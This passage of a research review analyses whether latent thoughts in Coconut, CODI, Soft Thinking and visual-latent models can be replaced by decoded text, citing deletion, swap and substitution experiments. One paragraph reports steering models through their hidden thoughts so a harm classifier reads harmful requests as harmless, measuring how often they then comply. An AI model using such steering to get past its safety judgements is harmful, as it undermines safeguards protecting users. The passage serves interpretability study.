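| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.1% | 22.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 33.7% | 27.8% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 29.2% |
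| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% | 36.1% |

Cywiński and colleagues ran the CODI and Llama experiment earlier and found that thinking raised the score by about 5 points, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who report both results, found that it lowered the score by 2.4. Both effects are much smaller than the 25 points that the single-mode CODI model loses when given average thoughts. These small effects are compatible with that large loss because a model that has always had six thoughts before answering can come to depend on them, even if a similar model that has also practised answering directly can do almost as well without them. The extra training goals also seem to have hurt latent reasoning, since Coconut on GPT-2 fell from 33.1% to 22.1% with thoughts. A substitution test on the multi-mode version would have almost no effect to measure, compared with 26 points on the single-mode version of the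 same model.

Li and colleagues zeroed one latent thought at a time in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B, and measured how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, several of these models changed 10% to 20% or more of their answers, depending on the step. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. The most sensitive step was often in the middle of the sequence. Coconut models generally changed more answers than CODI models built on the same network, and stronger networks changed fewer.

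These rates would be a poor guide to how much the six thoughts contribute together. Li and colleagues traced how changing one thought affects what the model would answer at each later step, and found that the effect often skips the steps in between. In Coconut, the effect tends to go directly from an early thought to the last one, whereas in written reasoning it mostly passes from each step to the next. Every thought could therefore have a low flip rate on its own even if removing all six would cause a large loss.

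Their own early-stopping test asks how soon the correct answer becomes available. For each problem, they find the first step $k_i$ at which the model would answer correctly if stopped, and then report

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{k_i \le k\},$$

the fraction of the $N$ problems solved by step $k$ or earlier. On CommonsenseQA this fraction rises quickly and levels off within a few steps. On GSM8K it often keeps rising until the sixth. That agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe about arithmetic, but $S(k)$ can never fall: a problem counts as solved even if the model is right after two thoughts and wrong after six. Some of the late rise may come from having more chances to hit the right answer, so the stable match is better evidence that later thoughts are needed.

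### Models that need the slot filled but ignore its content

Deleting a model's latent thoughts and replacing them can give opposite results on the same model. The clearest case comes from Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, who study latent reasoning built from pictures of text. Training turns a written solution into an image, encodes the image as vectors, and teaches the model to generate similar vectors from the question alone. Wei and colleagues intervened on two existing systems. Render-of-Thought (RoT) uses continuous vectors, while DLR, from *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, chooses its latent steps from a finite codebook.

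| What fills the latent positions | RoT | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latents | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Latents from another problem | 0.42 | about 0.53 |
| A constant | 0.43 | about 0.53 |
| Random vectors of matched size | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.51 |

RoT stops working when its latents are removed, so by the usual deletion test they are causally necessary. But latents from a different problem work almost as well as the right ones, and a constant works just as well. RoT needs vectors of a familiar kind in those positions to answer, but their content makes almost no difference. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues could not recover any chain of reasoning by decoding RoT's latents.

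For a substitution test, RoT is a trap. Suppose that an experimenter takes deletion as the floor and puts back vectors re-encoded from text. If these vectors resemble RoT's own, even text from the wrong problem could score a recovered share of

$$\frac{0.42-0.01}{0.43-0.01} \approx 0.98.$$

If the experimenter puts in ordinary word embeddings instead, accuracy might fall to 0.01, and the same text would look worthless. Both results would reflect the form of the input. When the floor is the accuracy with latents from another problem, it differs from the original accuracy by only 0.01, so the test can't show whether the text is sufficient.

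DLR fails in another way. Its codes contain intermediate steps that a decoder can recover, but the model answers from the question and loses at most two points whatever happens to the codes. Removing the question from the answering stage while keeping the codes cuts accuracy to 0.01. A substitution test therefore could not distinguish a fully correct readout of DLR's codes from nonsense, because both would pass easily.

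Wei and colleagues trace both failures to the training objective. Leaving out the averaging over examples, it has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x, z) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{repr}}(z, c),$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ the latents, $y$ the answer, $c$ the written solution, and $\lambda$ a weight. The first term rewards a correct answer, which the model can work out from $x$ alone. The second makes $z$ resemble the solution or allow its reconstruction, whether or not the answer uses it. Nothing in the sum connects the two.

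Their own system, CALR, adds that connection by training the latents through a reader that can't see the question, so the information it uses has to pass through $z$. CALR also trains the latents to be decodable into the written solution. The version that sees the question when answering scores 63.8% on GSM8K-Aug with 32 latents, against 37.8% for RoT with the same number. Giving CALR latents from another problem cuts its accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though it still sees the right question. The same base model, trained to answer directly, gets 26.2%, so CALR apparently follows the wrong latents instead of falling back on the question. The 1.4% therefore includes harm from misleading content, and accuracy might be higher with uninformative latents.

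Kshirsagar found a pattern close to RoT's in chess, though with an important difference. He trained Qwen3-14B to explain and choose moves, replaced sections of the written explanation with continuous thoughts in stages, and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that depended first on whether the move was legal. The share of legal moves rose from 48% before reinforcement learning to 61% after it, while agreement with a chess engine's preferred move stayed flat. Both before and after reinforcement learning, replacing the thoughts with a single fixed vector or with noise of matched size left performance unchanged, and deleting them lowered it slightly. Replacing them with exact zeros reduced the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after.

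In a rerun of the later model on ten times as many positions, deletion again caused a small loss, and the fixed vector and the noise again caused none. Kshirsagar concludes that latent training mainly improved the model's weights and that the thoughts don't act as a scratchpad during play. The evidence supports this for move legality in one model. Legality can mostly be checked against the board in the prompt, so the task may not require the intermediate results that a thought could hold.

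Matched noise ruins RoT but leaves the chess model unharmed. Deletion makes one of the two models fail and has only a mild effect on the other. No replacement is neutral for every model. Zeros can be especially disruptive, so Li and colleagues' flip rates may be too high.

### Exchanging thoughts in larger Coconut models

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed Soft Thinking) fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA and tested them on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They ran each model with five continuous thoughts and swapped those thoughts between questions. For comparison, they also ran each model with written reasoning and swapped that between questions.

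| Model | Continuous thoughts: own → exchanged | Answers changed | Written reasoning: own → exchanged | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% |

The change in accuracy understates the effect. With exchanged thoughts, Falcon loses only 3.4 points but changes almost a quarter of its answers, presumably because newly correct answers offset many of the newly incorrect ones. The thoughts therefore influence Falcon's answers but add little to its accuracy.

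In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to steer the models through their thoughts. They trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from the hidden states, then shifted the thoughts by the smallest amount that made the classifier treat a harmful request as harmless. GPT-4o judged whether the model then complied. Shifting the continuous thoughts succeeded in 0% to 9.6% of cases, depending on the model, while shifting the written reasoning succeeded in 11.9% to 57.9%. The same pattern held when they tried to give the models a more cheerful persona.

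Zhang and colleagues interpret the thoughts as placeholders. The MMLU results fit that interpretation, but the models had learned to use continuous thoughts on PrOntoQA, one of the tasks Coconut models can do without them. Nothing in that training taught the models to put exam knowledge or safety judgements in the thoughts. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, since a written passage usually spans many more positions than five. The study gives no reason to doubt the losses that Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured on arithmetic, where the models had trained with thoughts on the task itself.

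### Visual latents

The same question arises in models that answer questions about images and produce a few continuous vectors as intermediate "visual" steps. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four of them: LVR, LanteRn, Monet and ILVR. These models were trained to produce vectors close to the encoding of a helpful picture, usually a crop of the original image. Viveiros and colleagues either skipped the vectors or replaced them with zeros, noise, or the encoding of a crop from an unrelated image.

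On two benchmarks of visual perception, every model had at least one replacement that kept its accuracy within 2 points of normal. Choosing the best of four replacements makes this result slightly more likely, but in significance tests, too, no model did significantly better with its own vectors than under every replacement. One harmless replacement is enough to show that a model can do without the original content, even if others lower its accuracy, because those others may simply be unsuitable. On VisCoT, the main training dataset for three of the models, replacing the vectors with zeros cut the accuracy of one version of Monet from 76% to 41%, but skipping them raised it to 78%.

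The models may ignore their latent vectors because the vectors are poor. VisCoT includes the correct crops, so Viveiros and colleagues gave the models encodings of those crops directly, but no model gained more than 4 points. A crop adds nothing to an image the model already has. When the researchers hid the relevant part of the image during training and testing, LanteRn scored 75% with the correct encodings and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones.

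They also trained LanteRn on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where the helpful picture shows the rotation. It scored 86% with encodings of the correct picture, 30% with encodings of another picture, and 33% with the vectors it generated itself. So a model can learn to rely on its latent positions and still be unable to fill them usefully. A substitution test compares the decoded text with the model's own vectors, which here scored only about 3 points higher than encodings of the wrong picture.

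*UniVLR* (2026) offers contrary evidence from a visual model that generates no written reasoning. The model lost accuracy on HRBench, an image benchmark, whether its latents were replaced with zeros, had noise added or were all replaced with copies of the first one. Zeros and noise could lower accuracy simply because they are unfamiliar to the model. Repeating a real latent is a fairer test, though a repeated sequence is still unusual. Latents from another image would show more directly whether content matters. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) tests whether Monet's latents hold enough information to answer from. With only the latents to go on, the model did worse on 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same image regions than it did by guessing from the question's text.

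### Where a substitution test has room

The most promising standard models for this test are three single-mode arithmetic models: CODI on GPT-2, CODI on Llama, and Coconut on GPT-2. Replacing their latent thoughts with average thoughts lowers accuracy by 25 to 31.5 points, which is the gap that decoded text could recover. Their thoughts also often decode into correct solution steps, so the text is worth testing. For Coconut on Llama, the gap is 5.8 points, which is usable only with a large test set, because a one-point error in the accuracy with text would change the recovered share by 0.17, compared with 0.03 for CODI on GPT-2.

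The latent thoughts don't affect accuracy in Coconut and CODI models fine-tuned on PrOntoQA or ProsQA, or in RoT, DLR or the chess model, so accuracy can't show whether the decoded text is sufficient. For the larger Coconut models on MMLU and the visual models that Viveiros and colleagues tested, any effect is too small for accuracy to show much. An experimenter could still check which answers change, since Falcon's sometimes do, but high agreement would be weak evidence that the text is sufficient when most answers also stay the same with the wrong thoughts.

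CALR's answers depend heavily on its latent thoughts, and it has a decoder that writes out its solution. However, its designers trained it to rely on decodable latents, so a good result there would be weak evidence about models without that training. The wide from-scratch Coconut models also depend on their thoughts, but vocabulary projection is unusually coarse for them because their vocabulary has only 40 symbols, and 40 scores can't determine a vector of 768 numbers.

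An experimenter should try several kinds of latents that contain nothing about the problem and use the model's highest accuracy with them as the floor. Deleting the latents, if it were the only test, would have made RoT look like the ideal subject. Even in a suitable model, many problems are uninformative because the model can solve them without its own thoughts. CODI on Llama still gets 31% of its arithmetic problems right with average thoughts. The experimenter can look separately at the problems the model solves only with its own thoughts, where the text has the most accuracy to restore. The model will have failed some of these only because the average thoughts disrupted its processing, so the experimenter should also run the same problems with text from another problem as a control.

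## Replacing soft tokens with the single most likely word

A substitution test is easiest to run on soft tokens. A soft token is a weighted average of word embeddings, so the experimenter can put the embedding of the word with the largest weight in the same position. Nothing needs re-encoding, and the number of positions stays the same. Unlike in Coconut, the substitute is more familiar to the model than the original, because an ordinary language model has only received single words as input. Accuracy can therefore rise when words replace soft tokens, which makes the substitution gap negative.

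### Swapping one soft token

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues had two models, the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B, use Soft Thinking on problems from MATH500, GSM8K (500 problems) and AIME 2024 (30 competition problems). At every 50th step, they ran the model twice on the same position, once with the soft token and once with the embedding of its most probable word.

The two runs produced almost the same hidden states. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also projected the hidden states at five layers onto the vocabulary and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two runs' word probabilities, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. For QwQ-32B on MATH500, the divergence was at most about 0.1. It was largest at the first and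 last layers and fell to about 0.0001 in the middle.

The last layer matters most for a substitution test because it determines the next word. A divergence of 0.0001 means no word's probability can differ by more than 0.7 percentage points between the two runs, but 0.1 allows a difference of up to 22 points. A difference that large could change the next word when two candidates are close in probability, and could then change everything the model generates afterwards.

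The high similarity is unsurprising because most of the soft tokens gave nearly all their weight to one word. The entropy of a soft token's weights is 0 when one word has all the weight and 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms) when two words share it equally. The average entropy was 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B and 0.10 in Qwen2-1.5B. In a two-word mixture, an entropy of 0.18 means that one word has about 95.5% of the weight, and 0.10 means that it has about 98%. If the two embeddings are equally long and at right angles, the 95.5% mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.999 to its top word before the model processes it, so the swap barely changes the vector.

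A minority of steps probably have much more mixing than these averages indicate. In QwQ-32B, the standard deviation of the entropy was 0.34, almost twice the mean, although entropy can't be negative. If three quarters of the steps put all their probability on one word and the rest split it evenly between two, the mean would be 0.17 and the standard deviation 0.30, close to the real figures. Replacing a soft token with one word is most likely to lose information at the mixed steps, but an average over all steps mostly reflects the unmixed ones. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the more uncertain steps seemed to involve a choice between prepositions or punctuation marks rather than between the key items in a problem. If that is typical, the discarded words rarely matter to the solution.

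An experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who designed Soft Thinking, suggests that the method works because its mixtures stay close to single words. At each step, they gave QwQ-32B an unweighted average of the embeddings of the five most probable words, so that the top word no longer dominated. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 6.7%, compared with 73.3% when the words kept their normal weights.

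Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured internal similarity in their swaps, not the accuracy of final answers, so their results don't give a substitution gap. They also made only one replacement at a time, and the model's stored computations for earlier positions still came from soft tokens.

### Mixtures with more than one serious candidate

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the soft token with its top word and, as a useful control, with the second most likely word. They collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 and 2025 and ran the model with the soft token, with the top word alone and with the runner-up alone. The soft token's next-word predictions were nearly always close to the top word's and often almost as different from the runner-up's as the measure allows. So replacing a soft token with the wrong word does change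 the prediction, but the soft token may behave like the top word because that word has a large weight.

To rule out that explanation, Wu and colleagues selected steps at which the top word and the runner-up led to different predictions, and gave the two words weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They then projected the hidden states onto the vocabulary at each layer. In the first two or three layers, the mixture's ten highest-ranked words increasingly included words that ranked highly for each input word alone. In later layers, the overlap with the five highest-ranked words for the top word rose to 100%, while the overlap with the runner-up's five fell, though not to zero, because the two lists share some words.

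This result bears on the theory behind Soft Thinking. Let $f(v)$ be the probability that the model gives a certain answer when its first reasoning input is the vector $v$. In written reasoning, the overall probability of that answer is the average of $f$ over every possible first word $w$, weighted by the word's probability $p_w$. Zhang and colleagues replace that average with a single run on the mixture of the embeddings $e_w$:

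$$\sum_{w} p_w\, f(e_w) \approx f\Big(\sum_{w} p_w\, e_w\Big).$$

They repeat the approximation at each later step. It is accurate if the model's output changes roughly in proportion to the weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the next-word probabilities would then be 60% of those produced by the top word alone plus 40% of those produced by the runner-up alone. A list of ten words has room for the five most likely next words from each, so both sets should be well represented at the last layer. Wu and colleagues found that the top word's predictions dominated, which suggests that the approximation fails at the steps where following several paths would be most useful.

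Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested more extreme inputs, equal mixtures of randomly chosen words, on the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. However many words they mixed, the entropy of the projected word probabilities dropped sharply in the final layers. The entropy stayed high in a copy of the model with random weights, and the drop appeared gradually during pretraining. They conclude that models learn during pretraining to commit to one word. But a confident next-word prediction doesn't show which input words influenced it, so the comparison with the top word and the runner-up is better evidence about substitution.

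### Comparing whole runs

Replacing every soft token with its most likely word, and letting the model continue from that word, is greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable word. Comparing Soft Thinking with greedy decoding is therefore a substitution test that decodes each thought as it appears, and it shows whether the model could have reasoned in words all along.

Wu and colleagues made this comparison with three 32-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks: four sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and three programming tests. They also tested soft tokens with added noise and ordinary sampling, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probabilities. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, recalculated from the eight scores because three of the printed averages don't match them.

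| Model | Soft tokens | Greedy words | Noisy soft tokens | Sampled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.50 | 71.57 | 79.55 | 78.50 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.06 | 82.64 | 83.63 | 82.35 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 79.21 | 76.85 | 84.62 | 82.99 |

The substitution gap against greedy words is −0.1 points for the DeepSeek model, −2.6 for QwQ and 2.4 for Skywork, so using words doesn't consistently lower scores. Wu and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which soft tokens score 2 to 7 points below sampled words. That comparison is useful for deciding whether to use Soft Thinking, but it doesn't directly test this readout, because a sampled word often isn't the top word of a soft token.

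Separately generated runs are weaker evidence than a swap, which changes one input and keeps everything before it fixed. In whole runs, a single different word can lead the model to another method of solving the problem, so the final scores reflect both any information lost by using words and whether the new method happens to work. The smaller benchmarks add to the uncertainty, since one problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points in a single greedy run.

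Wu and colleagues measured how much the runs diverge. They joined the top words from each soft run into a readable trace and calculated its ROUGE-L score against the greedy run, which reflects how many words the two texts share in the same order. The soft traces were much more similar to the greedy runs than sampled traces were, but the similarity decreased as the runs got longer. Small differences that barely show up in a single swap can evidently accumulate.

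These traces would also allow a stricter test. The experimenter could let the soft run finish, give the model the trace of top words as completed reasoning and ask for the answer. This would test the words decoded from the original run, but Wu and colleagues used the traces only to compare wording. The trace that Zhang and colleagues print for 43 × 34 includes 172, 1,290 and the answer, 1,462, so the test would need to mask the answer.

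The mixture in that example does briefly contain a real choice about the calculation. The model gives weight both to multiplying by 4 and to multiplying by 30, with more on the 4, and a few steps later it multiplies by 4. Zhang and colleagues see this as Soft Thinking exploring two paths. Taking the top word would have led to the same choice but dropped the 30 sooner.

### The gains claimed for Soft Thinking

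Zhang and colleagues report better results for Soft Thinking than Wu and colleagues do. Across three models, its average score was 1.1 to 2.5 points higher than that of sampled words in mathematics and 0.5 to 0.9 points higher in programming. It also reached correct answers with 12% to 22% fewer tokens. Its gains over greedy words were 0.5 to 5.4 points in mathematics and 3.0 to 11.4 points in programming. Taken at face value, these gains are positive substitution gaps, and some are large.

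Part of the gain may come from how Zhang and colleagues chose the settings. They tried four entropy thresholds and four durations for Cold Stop, the rule that ends the reasoning after a long stretch of confident predictions, and reported the best combinations. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B solved 25 of the 30 problems (83.3%) with soft tokens and an average of about 23 (76.9%) over 16 attempts with sampled words. Choosing the best of 16 settings could produce a two-problem difference even if soft tokens had no advantage.

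Cold Stop also has a large effect. Without it, QwQ's soft-token score fell to 73.3% on AIME 2024 and from 62.7% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Both are below the scores for sampled words, which were 76.9% and 62.0%. Wu and colleagues used the same code but describe ending the reasoning only when the end-of-thinking marker becomes the most likely token, and they got 57.7% on LiveCodeBench. So the two studies roughly agree about soft tokens without Cold Stop. Because the rule needs only the model's word probabilities, it could also be applied to written reasoning, and a fair comparison would use it for both.

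### Adding randomness

Plain Soft Thinking makes no random choices, and Wu and colleagues argue that it therefore keeps reinforcing the model's most confident path. Their remedy is to add noise to the weights. If $\pi_i$ is the model's probability for word $i$, the new weight is

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log \pi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((g_k + \log \pi_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where each $g_i$ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. This procedure is called Gumbel-Softmax. A small $\tau$ gives nearly all the weight to one word, while a larger one produces a more even mixture.

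The noise also makes ordinary sampling the right comparison. The word with the largest value of $g_i + \log \pi_i$ is an exact random draw from the model's own probabilities, and it is also the top word in the noisy mixture. Replacing every noisy soft token with its top word therefore gives ordinary sampling, and the last two columns of the table show the effect of this substitution over whole runs. The noisy soft tokens score higher by 1.05, 1.28 and 1.63 points, so something in the mixtures may have helped the model beyond their top words.

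The advantage is small, and some of it may come from Wu and colleagues choosing $\tau = 0.5$ after trying seven values. Dirichlet sampling, another way of adding noise, averaged 78.36, 81.39 and 83.12, no better overall than sampled words. Wu and colleagues found that it produced either nearly single words or mixtures with little randomness, whereas Gumbel-Softmax allowed both softness and randomness.

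### Training on soft tokens and answering in words

The earlier models had all learned to reason in words, which puts soft tokens at a disadvantage. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to reason with soft tokens, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. During training, it added random noise to each soft token so that the model would try different lines of reasoning. It tested each model with soft tokens and with words and found that words generally worked better, even for the models trained on soft tokens.

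When Llama 3.2 3B answered with the single most likely word at each step, it scored 77.2% on GSM8K after soft training on that dataset and 75.9% after training on it with words. After training on MATH, it scored 44.5% on MATH-500 with soft training and 49.1% with word training. Soft training had a clearer benefit for Llama 3.1 8B. Training that model on GSM8K with words reduced its MATH-500 score from 44.4% to 20.2%, while soft training left it at 44.7%. Both models answered in words in all these tests, so the benefit must come from changes to the weights and not from using soft tokens while answering.

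The training may not have needed mixtures either. The study also tested "fuzzy" tokens, which are almost exactly the top word's embedding with the same kind of noise added. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B scored 76.7% after fuzzy training, close to the 77.2% after soft training. After training on MATH, the fuzzy version scored higher on MATH-500, 48.5% against 44.5%. The noise may therefore account for much of the effect.

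*Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) reports scores that let readers calculate the gap within the same trained models. The method takes a correct written solution and computes the model's predicted word probabilities at every position. It turns these into soft tokens and trains the model on random blends of each soft token with the correct word's embedding. The table shows Gemma2-2B's GSM8K scores after this training and after ordinary training on written solutions, averaged over five runs.

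| Input during reasoning | Ordinary training | Soft Teacher Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely word | 44.70% | 48.52% |
| Soft token | 41.62% | 43.31% |
| Equal blend of the two | 43.99% | 46.50% |
| Equal blend for one step, then words | 44.49% | 48.72% |

The substitution gap is −3.1 points after ordinary training and −5.2 after Soft Teacher Forcing, so words do better in both cases. Even giving soft tokens half the weight lowers the score. The blend in the last row gives the soft-trained model a slightly better start than words alone, but the 0.2-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Fahes and colleagues found that words worked best in most cases and made them the default. The ordinarily trained model also lost 1.5 to 3.0 points with soft tokens on three other mathematics datasets.

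A zero or negative gap means that words are sufficient for the score, but not that they reproduce what the model did with soft tokens. Gemma2-2B's average scores can't show how many answers became wrong after the switch to words, because answers that became correct offset them.

The gap can also be negative because the soft run performs poorly. Soft Teacher Forcing trains on soft tokens produced by a model reading the correct solution. In a soft test run, the model reads its own earlier soft tokens instead, so errors can accumulate in ways that training didn't cover. When Fahes and colleagues made training more like a test run by generating soft tokens one after another, performance fell once the chain was longer than a few steps. Words may do better because they give the model a familiar input at each step, even if they discard information that a better-trained model could have used.

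Some evidence suggests that soft tokens contain useful information for training. Fahes and colleagues replaced the soft token in their training blend with the most likely word, again testing with words. This top-word version scored 48.35% on GSM8K, close to the 49.28% of a version that mixed the five most likely words. On MATH it scored 13.76%, compared with 16.20% for the five-word version and 14.44% for ordinary training. The top word can therefore be enough when the model answers but a poorer substitute during training.

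### More varied attempts

The strongest results for soft reasoning come from tests that allow several attempts. The usual measure is pass@32, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts, while pass@1 is its accuracy on a single attempt. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2026) reports both for Soft Latent Thinking, a method that mixes 12,288 or 24,576 learned vectors, depending on the model, instead of the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. The vectors start as the embeddings of common words and change during reinforcement learning. Gumbel noise makes each attempt different.

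The table compares it with written reasoning, both untrained and trained with GRPO (a common reinforcement learning method), and with SofT-GRPO, an earlier method that uses noisy mixtures of ordinary words. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reasoning | DeepSeek 1.5B, pass@1 | DeepSeek 1.5B, pass@32 | Llama 3B, pass@1 | Llama 3B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, no further training | 58.09 | 83.23 | 25.79 | 56.26 |
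| Words, GRPO | 61.28 | 82.39 | 32.60 | 55.32 |
| Soft tokens, SofT-GRPO | 61.39 | 85.18 | 32.83 | 57.06 |
| Soft Latent Thinking | 57.32 | 86.22 | 26.58 | 60.70 |

Soft Latent Thinking has the highest pass@32 in both models, 3.0 and 4.4 points above untrained written reasoning. On a single try, it is 4 to 6 points worse than written reasoning trained with GRPO. Koriagin and colleagues attribute this to its more varied attempts, which are individually less precise but together more likely to include a correct one. SofT-GRPO matches trained written reasoning on a single try and beats it by 1.7 to 2.8 points over 32 tries, so a soft method can improve variety without lowering single-try accuracy. Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage for their noisy soft tokens over words on MATH500, in untrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

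Soft Latent Thinking is harder to test by substitution because its mixtures no longer consist of word embeddings. Koriagin and colleagues came close to such a test when they restored the original word-based vectors but kept the rest of the trained DeepSeek model. On AIME 2024, pass@1 fell only from 28.7% to 28.3%, and pass@32 from 80.0% to 76.7%, a difference of one problem. Ordinary soft tokens over the full vocabulary also gave a pass@32 of 80.0% in the same trained model. The learned vectors seem to matter little for pass@32 on this benchmark, but the model used mixtures in each case, and the comparisons don't include the same trained model reasoning in sampled words.

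*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* includes that comparison for its own models, and words generally gave the best pass@1 and pass@32. After soft training on MATH, Llama 3.2 3B using sampled words solved 82.2% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 78.7% for the word-trained model. The soft-trained model kept its extra variety when words replaced the soft tokens.

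## What decoded tokens keep and lose in Coconut and CODI

Replacing a Coconut or CODI thought with a word is a much bigger change than replacing a soft token with its top word. No known study replaces every thought of a trained Coconut or CODI model with a word and reports how many final answers stay correct, although such a result may exist in an appendix or unpublished code. The evidence on these models is therefore indirect.

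### Two experiments that come close

CODI's thoughts often decode into the intermediate results of a problem. Shen and colleagues tested whether a GPT-2 that wrote out such results would do as well as CODI by training new GPT-2 models on solutions in the style of the decoded thoughts. One version lists only intermediate results, such as "20, 7, 27", and then gives the answer, 9. The other version adds operators ("×, 20, ×, 7, +, 27"), because some CODI thoughts decode into operators.

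| GPT-2 model | Accuracy on GSM8k |
|---|---|
| Answers directly | 19.1% |
| Writes intermediate results | 34.0% |
| Writes operators and results | 35.7% |
| CODI | 43.7% |
| Writes full equations | 44.1% |

With the direct-answer model as the floor, the list of results would have a recovered share of

$$\frac{34.0-19.1}{43.7-19.1} \approx 0.61,$$

and the version with operators 0.67. The 1.7 points between them are within sampling error on 1,319 test problems.

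These figures don't come from a true substitution test, because the new models never received anything decoded from CODI. Each wrote its own results at test time, so if it got the 27 wrong, the error counted against the text even if CODI had computed 27 correctly. The new models also had less room to calculate. Full equations take 25 tokens on average and contain the same results, yet the model that writes them scores 10 points higher than the one that lists only results. Writing "600×30/100" before "180" probably helps a model get the 180 right. So a list of results can contain enough information to reach the answer even if it is hard for a model to produce.

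Shen and colleagues conclude that CODI learns richer information from its teacher task than it could by imitating the decoded results. The scores show that CODI isn't equivalent to a GPT-2 trained on its decoded pattern, which lists results without equations. But the extra information could be in CODI's weights rather than its thoughts, since the teacher task also trains the same network on equations, which the results-only model's training left out. That results-only model would be a good reader for a real substitution test because it is already trained to answer from a list of results. An experimenter could give it the lists decoded from CODI's runs and compare its answers with CODI's.

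The other experiment intervenes in trained models while they reason. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, worked with Coconut and CODI versions of three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One of their edits pulls each thought $h$ part of the way towards a soft token $\tilde e$:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\tilde e, \qquad \tilde e = E^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}(o/\tau).$$

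Here $E$ is the embedding matrix, $o$ is the model's word scores at the previous position, and $\tau$ again sets how evenly the weight is spread. At $\alpha = 1$ the soft token would replace the thought, making the experiment a full substitution test. Chang and colleagues only nudge the thought toward it, so the original vector stays in the mixture.

Nudging the thoughts towards the vocabulary raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points on three arithmetic benchmarks, which suggests that the move does not hurt performance. The result may not show much more than that, because Chang and colleagues tried four other edits, based on quite different ideas, and each raised every score too, by up to 1.8 points. They compared the nudge with unedited thoughts, but comparing it with a random edit of the same size would show whether the direction matters.

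### What the text for one problem would contain

For Carmen's puzzle problem (10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70), Dilgren and Wiegreffe print the full row of top tokens: a separator, 30, an end-of-text marker, a separator, 40, a separator, and 70. The row is missing the operators and the four operands from the question.

That row has seven entries, although the model uses six thoughts. The latent phase produces seven vectors because the position of the opening marker already yields one, but the model feeds only the first six back in. The seventh, which decodes to 70, comes just before the closing marker and by a strict definition isn't a continuous thought. Copying out the whole row gives the reader the answer, so the experimenter has to mask it. If the experimenter replaces only the six thoughts, the text includes 30 and 40, and the model still has to add them.

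A reader who has the question probably needs only 30 and 40, because the question calls for a total and the text gives two amounts of time. Without the question, the same text could lead to 70, 10 or 1,200. The end-of-text marker is harder to handle because GPT-2 learned in pretraining that it separates unrelated documents, so its embedding in the third slot might disrupt the model in a way the original vector didn't. It would be sensible to run the test both with the literal tokens and with neutral filler in place of the separators and markers.

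Longer lists include the missing factors, and the 30 reappears in second place just before the 70, where the addition requires it. But longer lists also include competing numbers. In another of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the problem asks how much she started with. The top tokens show 40 and then 140, and the model answers 140, apparently because it treats the allowance as money lost. The correct answer, 60, is sixth on the list at the answer position.

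A reader who follows the top tokens would give the model's own wrong answer, as a reader of a faithful text should. A reader given ten tokens per position might pick out the 60 and score higher than the model. A longer readout can therefore close the substitution gap while being a less accurate account of what the model did.

A trained decoder like the one in *SIM-CoT* could restore the operators. But SIM-CoT's training also shapes the latent thoughts, and on GPT-2 it outperforms Coconut by 8.2% and CODI by 4.3%. An equation decoded from a SIM-CoT model is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary Coconut thought contains.

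### How often a whole solution is readable

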